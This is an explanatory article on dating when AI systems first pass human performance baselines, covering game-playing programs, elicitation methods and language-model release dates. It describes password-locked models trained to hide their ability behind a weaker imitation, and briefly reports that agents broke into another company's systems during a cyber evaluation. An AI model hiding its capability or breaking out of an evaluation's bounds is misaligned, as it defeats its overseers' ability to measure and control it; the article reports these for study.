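# Dating the moment an AI system passes a human baseline: training, release or first elicitation

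## What a human-baseline crossing is

Researchers often measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving a system and a group of people the same test and noting when the system first does better. The people's score is a *human baseline*, and a *crossing* is the first time an AI score exceeds it. A baseline means little unless we know which people set it, because a novice and a champion may differ so widely on one test that machines pass the novice decades before the champion.

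Analysts can also measure the time between two such crossings. They pick a lower human score, the *entry threshold*, and a higher one, the *exit threshold*, and find the date on which an AI system first passed each. The *traversal time* is the second date minus the first. Suppose untrained adults correctly name 60 out of 100 birds from photographs, and experienced birdwatchers name 90. If a program first scores above 60 in March 2020, and one first scores above 90 in September 2023, the traversal time is three and a half years. The two programs can be unrelated, because the measure uses the best score achieved by any system to date.

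Choosing the dates is harder than subtracting them. Developers may release a program some time after finishing it, and someone may discover only later how to get its best score. These dates were usually close together for programs that play board games, but they can be far apart for language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### Five traversals and their dates

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, measured how long computers took to move through the range of human skill in five tasks. According to its summaries, they took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in chess, and over 30 years each in Go and English draughts (checkers). In StarCraft, a strategy video game, they took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, they took 3 years to go from untrained to trained human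 level.

| Task | Entry crossing | Exit crossing | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program with a beginner's rating, about 800 | 2006: Rybka 1.2, rated 2902, against 2851 for the best human | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987: programs better than beginners, by informed guesses | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, Ke Jie | over 30 years |
| English draughts | about 1956: Arthur Samuel's program appears on television | 1994: Chinook's match with the world champion, Marion Tinsley | about 38 years |
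| StarCraft | 1998: the game comes out | 2018: AlphaStar beats the professional known as MaNa | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2012: AlexNet wins a competition with 15.3% error | 2015: the ResNet paper reports about 4.5% error | 3 years |

The evidence behind these dates is uneven. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another. Its 1957 entry date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. A competing chart, also unsourced, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts dates the exit to 2006, when a rating list placed a machine above every human. It did not use Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov because winning one match does not establish a higher rating. Using 1997 would shorten the traversal from 49 years to 40.

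For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, did use a match. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie in May 2017. A short match proves little about general strength, so Grace added a second result: by October a newer version had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, she reasons, the newer one would win more than half. (This assumes that odds multiply from one pairing to the next, as they do under Elo: 89/11 times 11/89 is 1.)

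In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with Tinsley before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer and the title went to Chinook, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Six draws show parity, so on a strict definition this was not yet a crossing. The date when programs entered the human range is even less certain. AI Impacts weakly infers beginner-level play from a reported fifteen-point rise in IBM's share price after the company showed Samuel's program to shareholders, and it calls its draughts data "somewhat unreliable".

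*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1998. In private conversations, people who write StarCraft programs gave Korzekwa the impression that a program able to beat a new player had been possible since the game's release. The end date comes from the sequel, StarCraft II, in which an AI beat a player who stood about 13th in that year's professional circuit. The upper threshold is therefore lower than in chess or Go.

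AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) comes closest to the definition because it measures people and machines on one scale. Participants give five guesses for each picture and succeed if any is right. Five people, the researchers and some friends, did this without a time limit, and their median error was 19%. AI Impacts set the threshold for leaving the human range at 5.1% error, the result of a single annotator who had studied the categories and labelled 1,500 images. The winner of the first ImageNet competition, in 2010, had 28.2% error, and AlexNet was the first entrant below 19%.

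Analysts who choose different levels can get different times. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up AI Impacts' question, set its beginner level for ImageNet at roughly twice the 5.1% error rate and its superhuman level at half of 5.1%. It found that AI reached these levels in 2013 and 2017, four years apart. It also reports a Microsoft system with 4.94% error in February 2015, about ten months before the paper that AI Impacts used to date the exit. AI Impacts counted in whole years, so the earlier system would not have changed its result.

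### Why the choice of date seldom mattered

In each of these cases AI Impacts looked for the year in which someone showed or recorded a performance, not the year in which the developers finished the program. For a purpose-built program this usually matters little, because the developers test it as soon as they think it can win. The method of play is also part of the program, so nobody has to work out afterwards how to get a good move from a chess program.

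DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the main phase of AlphaStar's training, in which versions of the program played one another, ran for 14 days. The program beat one professional, trained for another week, and then beat a second, MaNa, on 19 December 2018. DeepMind announced the result on 24 January 2019, 36 days after the match. That delay is about half of one per cent of a 20-year traversal, but the two dates fall in different calendar years. Korzekwa's page gives the dates 1998 and 2018 but a duration of "~21" years, which fits the announcement better than the match. He does not explain the difference.

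AlphaStar's crossing is hard to date mainly because of the conditions it played under. In December 2018 it read the details of all visible units on the map directly, while a human player has to move a camera to see them. A version that had to use a camera, trained for only seven days, lost to MaNa in an exhibition match. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports complaints that the program won through superhuman speed and accuracy, and thinks them mostly correct. In October 2019 DeepMind (2019) presented an AlphaStar with a camera view and tighter limits on its actions. It had played on the game's European servers that summer and, as Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports, placed in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players. If the December match was unfair, the crossing dates to 2019. But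 that dispute is about whether the test was fair, and DeepMind responded to it with a newly trained program.

Secrecy can separate the date a program beats a human from the date the public learns of it. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in the week of 5 October 2015. The referee, Manning, recalls in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what the job was. The public learned of the result more than three months later, from a paper in *Nature* on 27 January 2016, which Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* covered. The exit date for Go has a similar weakness, because the version that beat Ke Jie in May 2017 had already beaten him three times in fast online games, the first of them on 30 December 2016. An error of a few months makes little difference to a traversal of thirty years, but it could greatly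 distort one that takes a single year.

### Weights, prompts and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one word or piece of a word at a time. Its response to any input depends on its *weights*, often many billions of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts. When training stops, the developer saves the weights, and nothing users type changes them after that.

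The text that a user gives the model is the *prompt*. With the same weights, a new prompt can produce a very different answer. Fine-tuning is further training and produces new weights. A *scaffold*, or harness, is software around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools, repeated attempts and choice of answer. An *elicitation method* is any way of getting better performance from fixed weights, whether by a prompt, a scaffold or a rule for sampling the output. Unlike with a chess program, the best way to use a language model is not settled when training ends, and people keep finding better ways afterward.

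Two methods published by Google researchers in 2022 illustrate this. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and asks how many it has now. In standard prompting, a solved example comes before the question: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer is 11. The model imitates the example by immediately stating an answer, 27, which is wrong.

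*Chain-of-thought prompting* rewrites the solved example to show the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The apple question stays the same, but the model now writes out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. The model continues from everything written so far, including its own output, so it only has to do one small sum at a time.

Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gain. To check whether the model merely benefits from producing more text before it answers, they had it write a row of dots first. To check whether the worked steps merely call up relevant knowledge, they moved the steps to after the answer. Both variants did about as well as standard prompting, which suggests that the gain comes from writing out the steps before answering. The method also needs suitable weights, since it helped only models with around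 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with standard prompting.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, keep the prompt and change the way of choosing the answer. The earlier method took the most probable next word at each step, which gives one chain per question, and a slip anywhere in that chain can spoil the result. *Self-consistency* draws words at random according to their probabilities, so that repeated attempts take different routes. It then ignores the reasoning and picks the most common final answer. Five attempts at the apple problem might run like this (the attempts are invented):

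- 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9.
- 23 + 6 = 29, and 29 − 20 = 9. Answer: 9.
- The stock falls by 20 − 6 = 14, and 23 − 14 = 9. Answer: 9.
- 23 − 20 = 3, with the new apples forgotten. Answer: 3.
- 23 + 20 + 6 = 49. Answer: 49.

The answer 9 wins with three votes. If the attempts end in answers a₁ to aₘ, the method chooses the value a that occurs most often among them. Wang and colleagues drew 40 attempts per question in their main experiments. They hypothesize that sound chains tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different answers. Even if the faulty chains agree, voting helps on any question that the model gets right more than half the time. For example, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.6, a majority of five is right with probability 0.68. But if a wrong answer is the most probable one, more attempts make it more likely to win. The method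 also needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

Self-consistency is among the simplest scaffolds. A script sends the model the same question many times, finds the number after "The answer is" in each output, and picks the most common one. More elaborate scaffolds may give the model a calculator or return a failed attempt for correction. These methods don't change the weights, so a model that falls short of a human baseline under one method may pass it under another, months after training ended.

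A crossing by a language model has three candidate dates. The *training date* is when the developer finished the weights that can pass the baseline. The *release date* is when people outside the developer could first use the model. The *elicitation date* is when a method first made the model score above the baseline.

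## The training date

The training date of a crossing is the day a developer finished the first weights that can score above the human baseline under some permitted elicitation method. If weights from 2022 score above the baseline only with a prompt invented in 2025, and no earlier weights can pass, the training date is in 2022.

The training date is the earliest day on which a developer finished weights that can score above the human baseline under at least one permitted elicitation method. This definition does not specify which weights count as finished or which methods an analyst should permit.

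### Which weights count

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to continue text from a vast collection, and the result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers adjust the weights further, for example so that the model follows instructions. One common technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the outputs that led to correct answers more likely. During both stages, developers save intermediate copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*.

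Each saved copy of a model is a separate set of weights, and the training date is the date of the earliest copy that can pass. If the base model can pass, the training date is no later than the end of pretraining, whatever the developer did afterwards. If a checkpoint from two months earlier can also pass, the date is the day of that checkpoint. The date is the end of post-training only if no earlier copy can pass.

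Researchers can test checkpoints when a developer makes them available. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tested checkpoints from open models of several sizes on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers also fine-tuned the checkpoints on each task. A pass after fine-tuning counts for the fine-tuned weights, which have a later date, and does not prove that the original checkpoint could have passed.

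### Ability that frozen weights do not show

The simplest way to get more from a model with fixed weights is to sample many answers to the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. On 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Because a right answer can be a lucky guess, they also read 105 chains of thought from a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that ended in correct answers to GSM8K problems, and judged over 90% of them sound.

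Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a test score also depends on picking the correct answer from those attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote and by two methods that use a reward model, a second network that rates answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. If the human baseline were 60%, the model would pass on coverage but fail on the score a user could actually get.

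Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got better results from base models while returning a single answer and using no checker. A language model assigns a probability to every complete answer. Their method, *power sampling*, raises each probability to a power (4 in the main experiments), which makes likely answers even more likely. Low-temperature sampling, a familiar shortcut, applies the power to each next word separately, so it can favour a different word. Suppose one complete answer starts with word A and has probability 0.4, while three start with word B and have probability 0.2 each. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours B. Power sampling gives A the same 0.16 but B only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours A, the start of the most likely answer.

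Nobody can compute this for every possible answer, so the algorithm approximates it. It writes a stretch of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or discards the new version according to the probabilities of the two versions. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before extending the text. The table gives the results in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on competition problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

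| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (new weights) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling added 25.2 points without changing the weights, but 19.4 of them came from low temperature alone, which is just a setting. In a later test on other models, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature. They found gains of only 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH500 and no consistent gain on AIME, a harder American school competition. The versions trained by reinforcement learning still scored about 10 or 11 points higher on MATH500 than the base models did with power sampling. If the human baseline were 80%, for instance, Qwen3-4B-Base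 would fail with power sampling (73.45%) and its reinforcement-trained version would pass (84.37%), so the model's earliest known pass would fall in post-training.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in the base model. Their evidence is coverage over many attempts, which has the weakness just described. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training can improve on the base model even by that measure. The researchers identified problems that a model could barely solve, or could not solve, in many attempts, gave it guidance from a teacher on those, and then applied reinforcement learning. Coverage over 256 attempts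 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Post-training can therefore add ability, so an analyst has to test the base model rather than assume that it would pass.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, elicited step-by-step reasoning without prompting for it. They kept the weights of six models frozen and used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to break the models' internal activity into *features*. They used 1,000 GSM8K training questions to find features that differed between prompts for a direct answer and prompts for step-by-step work. They then kept the direct prompt and raised one such feature, only at the first step of the answer.

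The intervention raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the GSM8K test questions from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% for chain-of-thought prompting. It raised Gemma-3-4B-Instruct's score from 8.4% to 74.0%, compared with 78.1%. It brought little or no gain on GPQA, where chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably help either. In the reverse experiment, He and colleagues suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B during chain-of-thought prompting. Its GSM8K score fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its answers stayed as long as before.

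The starting scores are low partly because the direct prompt produced very short answers, averaging 17 tokens for the Llama model (a token is a word or piece of a word). In five of the six models, plain chain-of-thought prompting beat the intervention on GSM8K, and combining the two added at most 4.8 points, so the technique would change the training date only for weights that fall just short of the human baseline. The technique matters more as evidence that a prompt can switch on something the weights already contain.

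### Limits on the permitted methods

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer an informal rule that a model has a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. A reasonable prompt for translating French words could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary.

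A theorem shows why some such rule is necessary. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single fixed Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program of very simple instructions, such as "move left" or "write 0", which the network carries out in its chain of thought. They designed the network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the theorem does not describe any actual chatbot. But if every prompt were permitted, their network would pass every baseline that a program can pass, and its training date would be the day they built it.

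If a model solves mathematics problems only when someone asks in Latin, its weights still pass the baseline. Translation adds no mathematics, so a scaffold may put each question into Latin as long as the translator does not also solve it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models much like this one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The training date is the day they finished those weights, even if nobody else ever guesses the password.

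*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has a capability only if its average performance over a range of prompts stays well above a threshold and holds up under small changes of wording. A model that must be prompted in Latin would probably not meet this definition. The training date concerns what the same paper calls *latent* capabilities, which prompting or intervention can draw out, as opposed to *absent* ones, which need training.

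If the prompt contains the answers to the test, the model only has to copy them, which a search function could do as well. Analysts can rule this out by fixing the prompt before they see the questions. A dictionary or a program in the prompt is harder to deal with because it also helps with unseen questions, so the analyst has to judge what the prompt contributes. A few worked examples, like the one about tennis balls, show a format to a model that can already add, while two hundred pages of algebra might teach it the subject. There is no sharp line between the two, but if analysts state a cap on prompt length, others can at least see where they drew it.

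Information can also leak in from another model's weights. Zhang and colleagues had a base model generate answers but substituted the reinforcement-trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, this recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. A pass obtained this way would not count for the base model, because the method uses the trained model at every step. In another experiment, they only forced the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. That raised the score from 10.00% to 13.23%, recovering 35% of the gain, and a single fixed word is surely little enough help to allow.

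Finally, suppose that a model writes a million answers to each question and a perfect checker picks a correct one whenever there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.001, that is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues note that any model that assigns every text some probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. Even a program that draws whole numbers below a million at random will, in a million draws, hit any given answer in that range 63% of the time. The method is ruled out because the checker must already contain the answers, so the ability comes from the checker.

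The conclusion is different when answers can be checked without an answer key. Software can verify a formal proof without a reference proof, and a human competitor could use the same software. Evaluators still have to decide how many attempts to allow. AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, kept improving up to a million samples per problem, so the limit can determine whether a model passes the human baseline. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability within a compute budget and requires a minimum probability of success on each task, which separates reliable solving from lucky guesses.

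Computation needs a limit for the same reason. Karan and Du's sampler generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, so a limit of five times would exclude it. But faster methods keep appearing. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a different algorithm for power sampling that has comparable accuracy and runs 7 to 40 times faster. If the analyst sets the limit in running time, such an algorithm can let old weights pass the baseline within that limit, which changes the training date even though the weights are the same.

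### Why the date can keep moving earlier

A training date depends on showing that certain weights can pass and that no earlier weights can. One successful test establishes the first claim, but no test can establish the second, because a failed retro-test (a newer method run on older weights) rules out only the methods that someone tried. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about any single model, noting that a hard-to-find prompt might always do better.

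Suppose the human baseline is 60 and there are three models. Model A, which finished training in March 2021, scores 30. Model B, finished in November 2021, scores 50, and model C, finished in June 2022, scores 65. The training date is June 2022. Two years later someone runs all three with a new scaffold, and A scores 41 and B scores 62. The training date is now November 2021, and a better scaffold might move it to March. The true date can therefore be no later than the recorded date, which moves later only if someone finds a fault in the test behind it or tightens the limits.

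Some failures are still more informative than others. Brown and colleagues gave several Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each competitive programming problem, and none of the models solved any. Some older models also still fail grade-school problems under methods devised later. Fine-tuning can add to this evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning password-locked models on a few good demonstrations often restored most of the hidden performance without the password. If an old model stays below the human baseline even after such fine-tuning, it is less likely that an undiscovered prompt would lift it past the baseline, though fine-tuning sometimes misses abilities too.

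### Running a fair retro-test

Before running anything, an analyst should fix the test, the baseline, the exact weights file, the methods, and the limits on tokens, attempts and prompt length. The analyst should develop the prompt on a separate set of practice questions, because trying 500 prompts on the test itself and reporting the best result partly fits the prompt to the test. On 120 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a two-point lead over the baseline could easily be due to chance.

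A model may also have passed by recall, if the test questions were in its training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey, cites findings that OpenAI's models do significantly better on benchmarks published before the model's release than on later ones, even after researchers adjust for difficulty. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched for task examples in the fine-tuning data of two models derived from LLaMA, an open model from Meta. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Vicuna's data contained 33 examples and Alpaca's contained none. Vicuna beat LLaMA on this task by 10.6%, and Alpaca beat it by 3.1%. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, and the researchers could search by hand only because these data sets were small.

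Old weights can be tested on questions written after training ended, which has the advantage that those questions cannot have been in the training data. But the old human score does not apply to new questions, so people have to take the new test too.

Newer models have often been trained on a kind of task that was rare in older models' training. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to base models and their fine-tuned versions, first on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, treating the majority answer as correct. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by 27.07 points on average. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead.

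This preparation changes the weights, so a pass after it would not count as a pass for the original weights. But it suggests that a retro-test in an unfamiliar format will underrate old weights. A prompt that demonstrates the format is a sensible first thing to try, and the newer models should get the same prompt.

All of this requires the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of an open model can test it again years later, but outsiders cannot test a model that ran only on its developer's servers once the developer has retired it. The record may then list an open model from 2023 as the first to pass, when a closed model from 2022 could have passed.

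Even when a model clearly passes the baseline, the analyst needs to know when its training ended, and developers rarely publish that. Researchers may identify a checkpoint by its training step instead of a date, as Zhang and colleagues do with step 460 of their run. Analysts can usually only bracket the date between the newest text in the training data and the model's release. If the data run to the end of September 2024 and the developer releases the model at the end of May 2025, training could have ended on any day in those eight months.

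## The release date

The *release date* of a crossing is the first day people outside the developer could use a model that can score above the human baseline. The day customers start using a model is hard to hide, unlike the day its training ends.

The training date and the release date of one crossing can come from different models. Suppose the human baseline is 65. In January, one company finishes training a model that scores 70, which it releases in June. In April, a rival finishes training a model that scores 75, which it releases in May. The first company's model sets the training date in January, and the rival's model sets the release date in May. The lag is four months, although the first company held its model for five months and the rival held its model for one.

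### What people call a release

People use "release" for at least six events. In an announcement, the developer tells the public that a model exists, perhaps with some scores, before anyone outside can use it. A paper describes the model and its results, and can also appear when outsiders have no access. In a restricted preview, the developer admits chosen organisations or testers. With a paid interface, customers use the model through a subscription app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. With general availability, anyone who pays and accepts the ordinary terms can use the model. Some developers also publish the weights, so people can download the model and run it themselves.

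An announcement or a paper alone does not meet the definition, because nobody outside the developer can use the model yet. The other four events meet it, but they give very different numbers of people access. Developers can skip any of these events or hold several on the same day.

The announced model can also have different weights from the released one. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and showed its scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, dates the release of o3 to 16 April 2025. The model that customers received was apparently not the one that produced the December scores. Anyone who takes a score from an announcement and a date from a release should check that both belong to the same weights.

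### GPT-6 Astra, stage by stage

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed through most of these events in about a month, in August and September 2026:

- On 7 August, OpenAI discussed Astra as an upcoming model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had run internal evaluations and could not rule out "critical" abilities in cyberattack, so it would slow development until it had the right safeguards.
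- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the critical rating and promised to make the model available "soon".
- On 3 September, OpenAI launched Astra for "a limited set of organizations". Its launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, promised access for paying ChatGPT users and through the API and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, "over the coming days".
- On 4 September, Business customers and subscribers to the Pro plans, at $100 or $200 a month, got access. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan followed a few hours later, as 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* records.
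- On 8 September, Amazon made the model generally available to customers of Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, as it announced in AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).
- On 9 September, Astra became an option in ChatGPT's voice feature, according to release notes from OpenAI (2026).

None of these stages included publishing the weights. The first outside organisations got the model 27 days after the Axios report, and Bedrock's customers got it five days after that. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the later day, 8 September, as the "model launch date", so an analyst who relied on it would use that date. A difference of five days seldom matters, but a difference of a month could change which of two competing companies is recorded as passing a baseline first.

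Even on a single day, access depended on the product. Notebookcheck explains that Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work, ChatGPT's agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, its tool for software development. They could not use it in the ordinary chat window, where OpenAI called the model GPT-6 Pro and reserved it for more expensive plans. A Plus subscriber who looked for Astra in the chat window on 5 September might have concluded that it was not out yet.

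The release date is harder to determine when the developer releases a model but blocks the ability that the test measures. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI states that its cyber results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, and not the default configuration. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and planned to give advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers, then through Daybreak Blue. If ExploitBench had a human baseline, Astra would have passed it. Customers had access to the model by early September, but most could not have reproduced the score. For a test like this, the analyst should record both the launch date and the date when outsiders got the unblocked version.

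OpenAI did not stage the release of its next Astra model in the same way. It announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and offered it the same day to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education customers in Work and Codex, and through the API, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). An analyst comparing the two models should therefore use the same kind of release date for both. General availability is usually the easiest to document, while the first restricted access is closer to the end of training.

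### How METR and Epoch AI date models

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing successfully. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to do the task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

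The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number for each AI model. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty, so models scored on different tests can be compared.

Both organisations attach these measurements to release dates. METR fits a trend of time horizon against public release date, and the slope gives a doubling time of about four months, according to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analysis. The announcement date and the date of METR's own test would both be more arbitrary. A company can announce a model months before anyone can use it, and the test date depends on when the developer grants access and how busy the testers are.

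METR's update log shows how irregular such dates would be. The table compares when METR added some models to its page with the release dates Epoch AI gives.

| Model | Released | Added by METR | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
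| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, but METR added Gemini to its log five days after it added GPT-5.4. If both models had passed some human baseline, the log dates would put them in the wrong order. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, that its capacity is limited and that it skips some models. In the spring of 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If nobody tested the first model to pass a baseline, a later model will be recorded as the first, whichever kind of date is used.

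Epoch AI can often work faster. In *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), it expected to add many results on the day of a model's release, and it links every evaluation to that release date. It usually traces the frontier by keeping only the models that beat every earlier release, a method that *Have AI capabilities accelerated* calls "SOTA on release" (SOTA stands for state of the art). This method would leave out the January model in the example at the start of this section, because a better one came out a month before it.

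Epoch also tried three other ways of building the series. One draws a straight line between successive records, so that more frequent releases do not by themselves look like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions about acceleration held under all four methods. That is reassuring for a trend over many models, but it does not make the date of any single crossing more accurate.

In the documentation for its database of 3,731 models, Epoch AI defines the "publication date" as the date of publication, announcement or release, so the dates do not all mark the same kind of event. If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th. If it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which can be wrong by six months.

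Two of Epoch's tables for the Capabilities Index also give different dates for some models. Falcon-40B, an open model, is dated 15 March 2023 in one and 25 May 2023 in the other, and the March date may be a mid-month placeholder. Grok-3 mini is dated 9 April 2025 in one table, for a beta version, and 24 June in the other. One table dates a model named "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" to 25 January 2024. Discrepancies of two or three months hardly affect a trend fitted over several years, but for timing a single crossing, the developer's own launch notice is a better source than a database.

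### The gap between training and release

The best-known gap between training and release is GPT-4's. People usually give August 2022 as the end of its training, and Epoch AI dates its release to 14 March 2023, about six and a half to seven and a half months later. If OpenAI fine-tuned the model further during that time, the weights that customers received were finished later, so less time passed before their release. If the August weights could already pass a given human baseline, however, the gap should be measured from August.

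For recent models, the public record offers clues about the gap between training and release but doesn't establish its full length. OpenAI had a version of Astra that it could evaluate by 7 August 2026, 27 days before the launch. If that version could pass a given baseline, weights that could pass it existed at least 27 days before Astra's release. But OpenAI was still working on the model. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI said the pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. According to *Path to Astra*, this included some training for Astra, and smaller-scale work continued afterwards under stricter controls. The weights that OpenAI released in September could have been days or months old.

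The interval for o3 was longer, almost four months from the announcement in December 2024 to the release in April 2025. The December weights were at least that old by the release, because OpenAI must have finished them before it could show their scores. The interval is weak evidence about the age of the April weights if those were different.

The frequency of releases also suggests how long companies hold finished models. Epoch AI lists seven successive versions in OpenAI's main series from GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, one every 56 days on average. If OpenAI had held each version as long as it held GPT-4, three or four finished versions would have been waiting at any time. A company under competitive pressure would have little reason to hold back that many, so the wait after the last round of training was probably shorter than GPT-4's. However, several of these versions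 may share one base model, and if that base model could already pass the baseline, the training date may be long before any of the releases.

The gap between the end of training and release could plausibly grow or shrink. Competition pushes companies to release quickly, while safety testing can hold a model back, as it did with Astra. The evidence doesn't establish which effect is stronger, because the figures for the three models aren't comparable. GPT-4's is measured from the reported end of training, o3's from an announcement, and Astra's from a report of internal tests. Epoch's database has no field for the date training ended, and it lists the number of hours training took for only 15% of models. Until developers publish the end date, nobody can tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and a change in it could be mistaken for a change in the speed of progress.

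### Models without a release date

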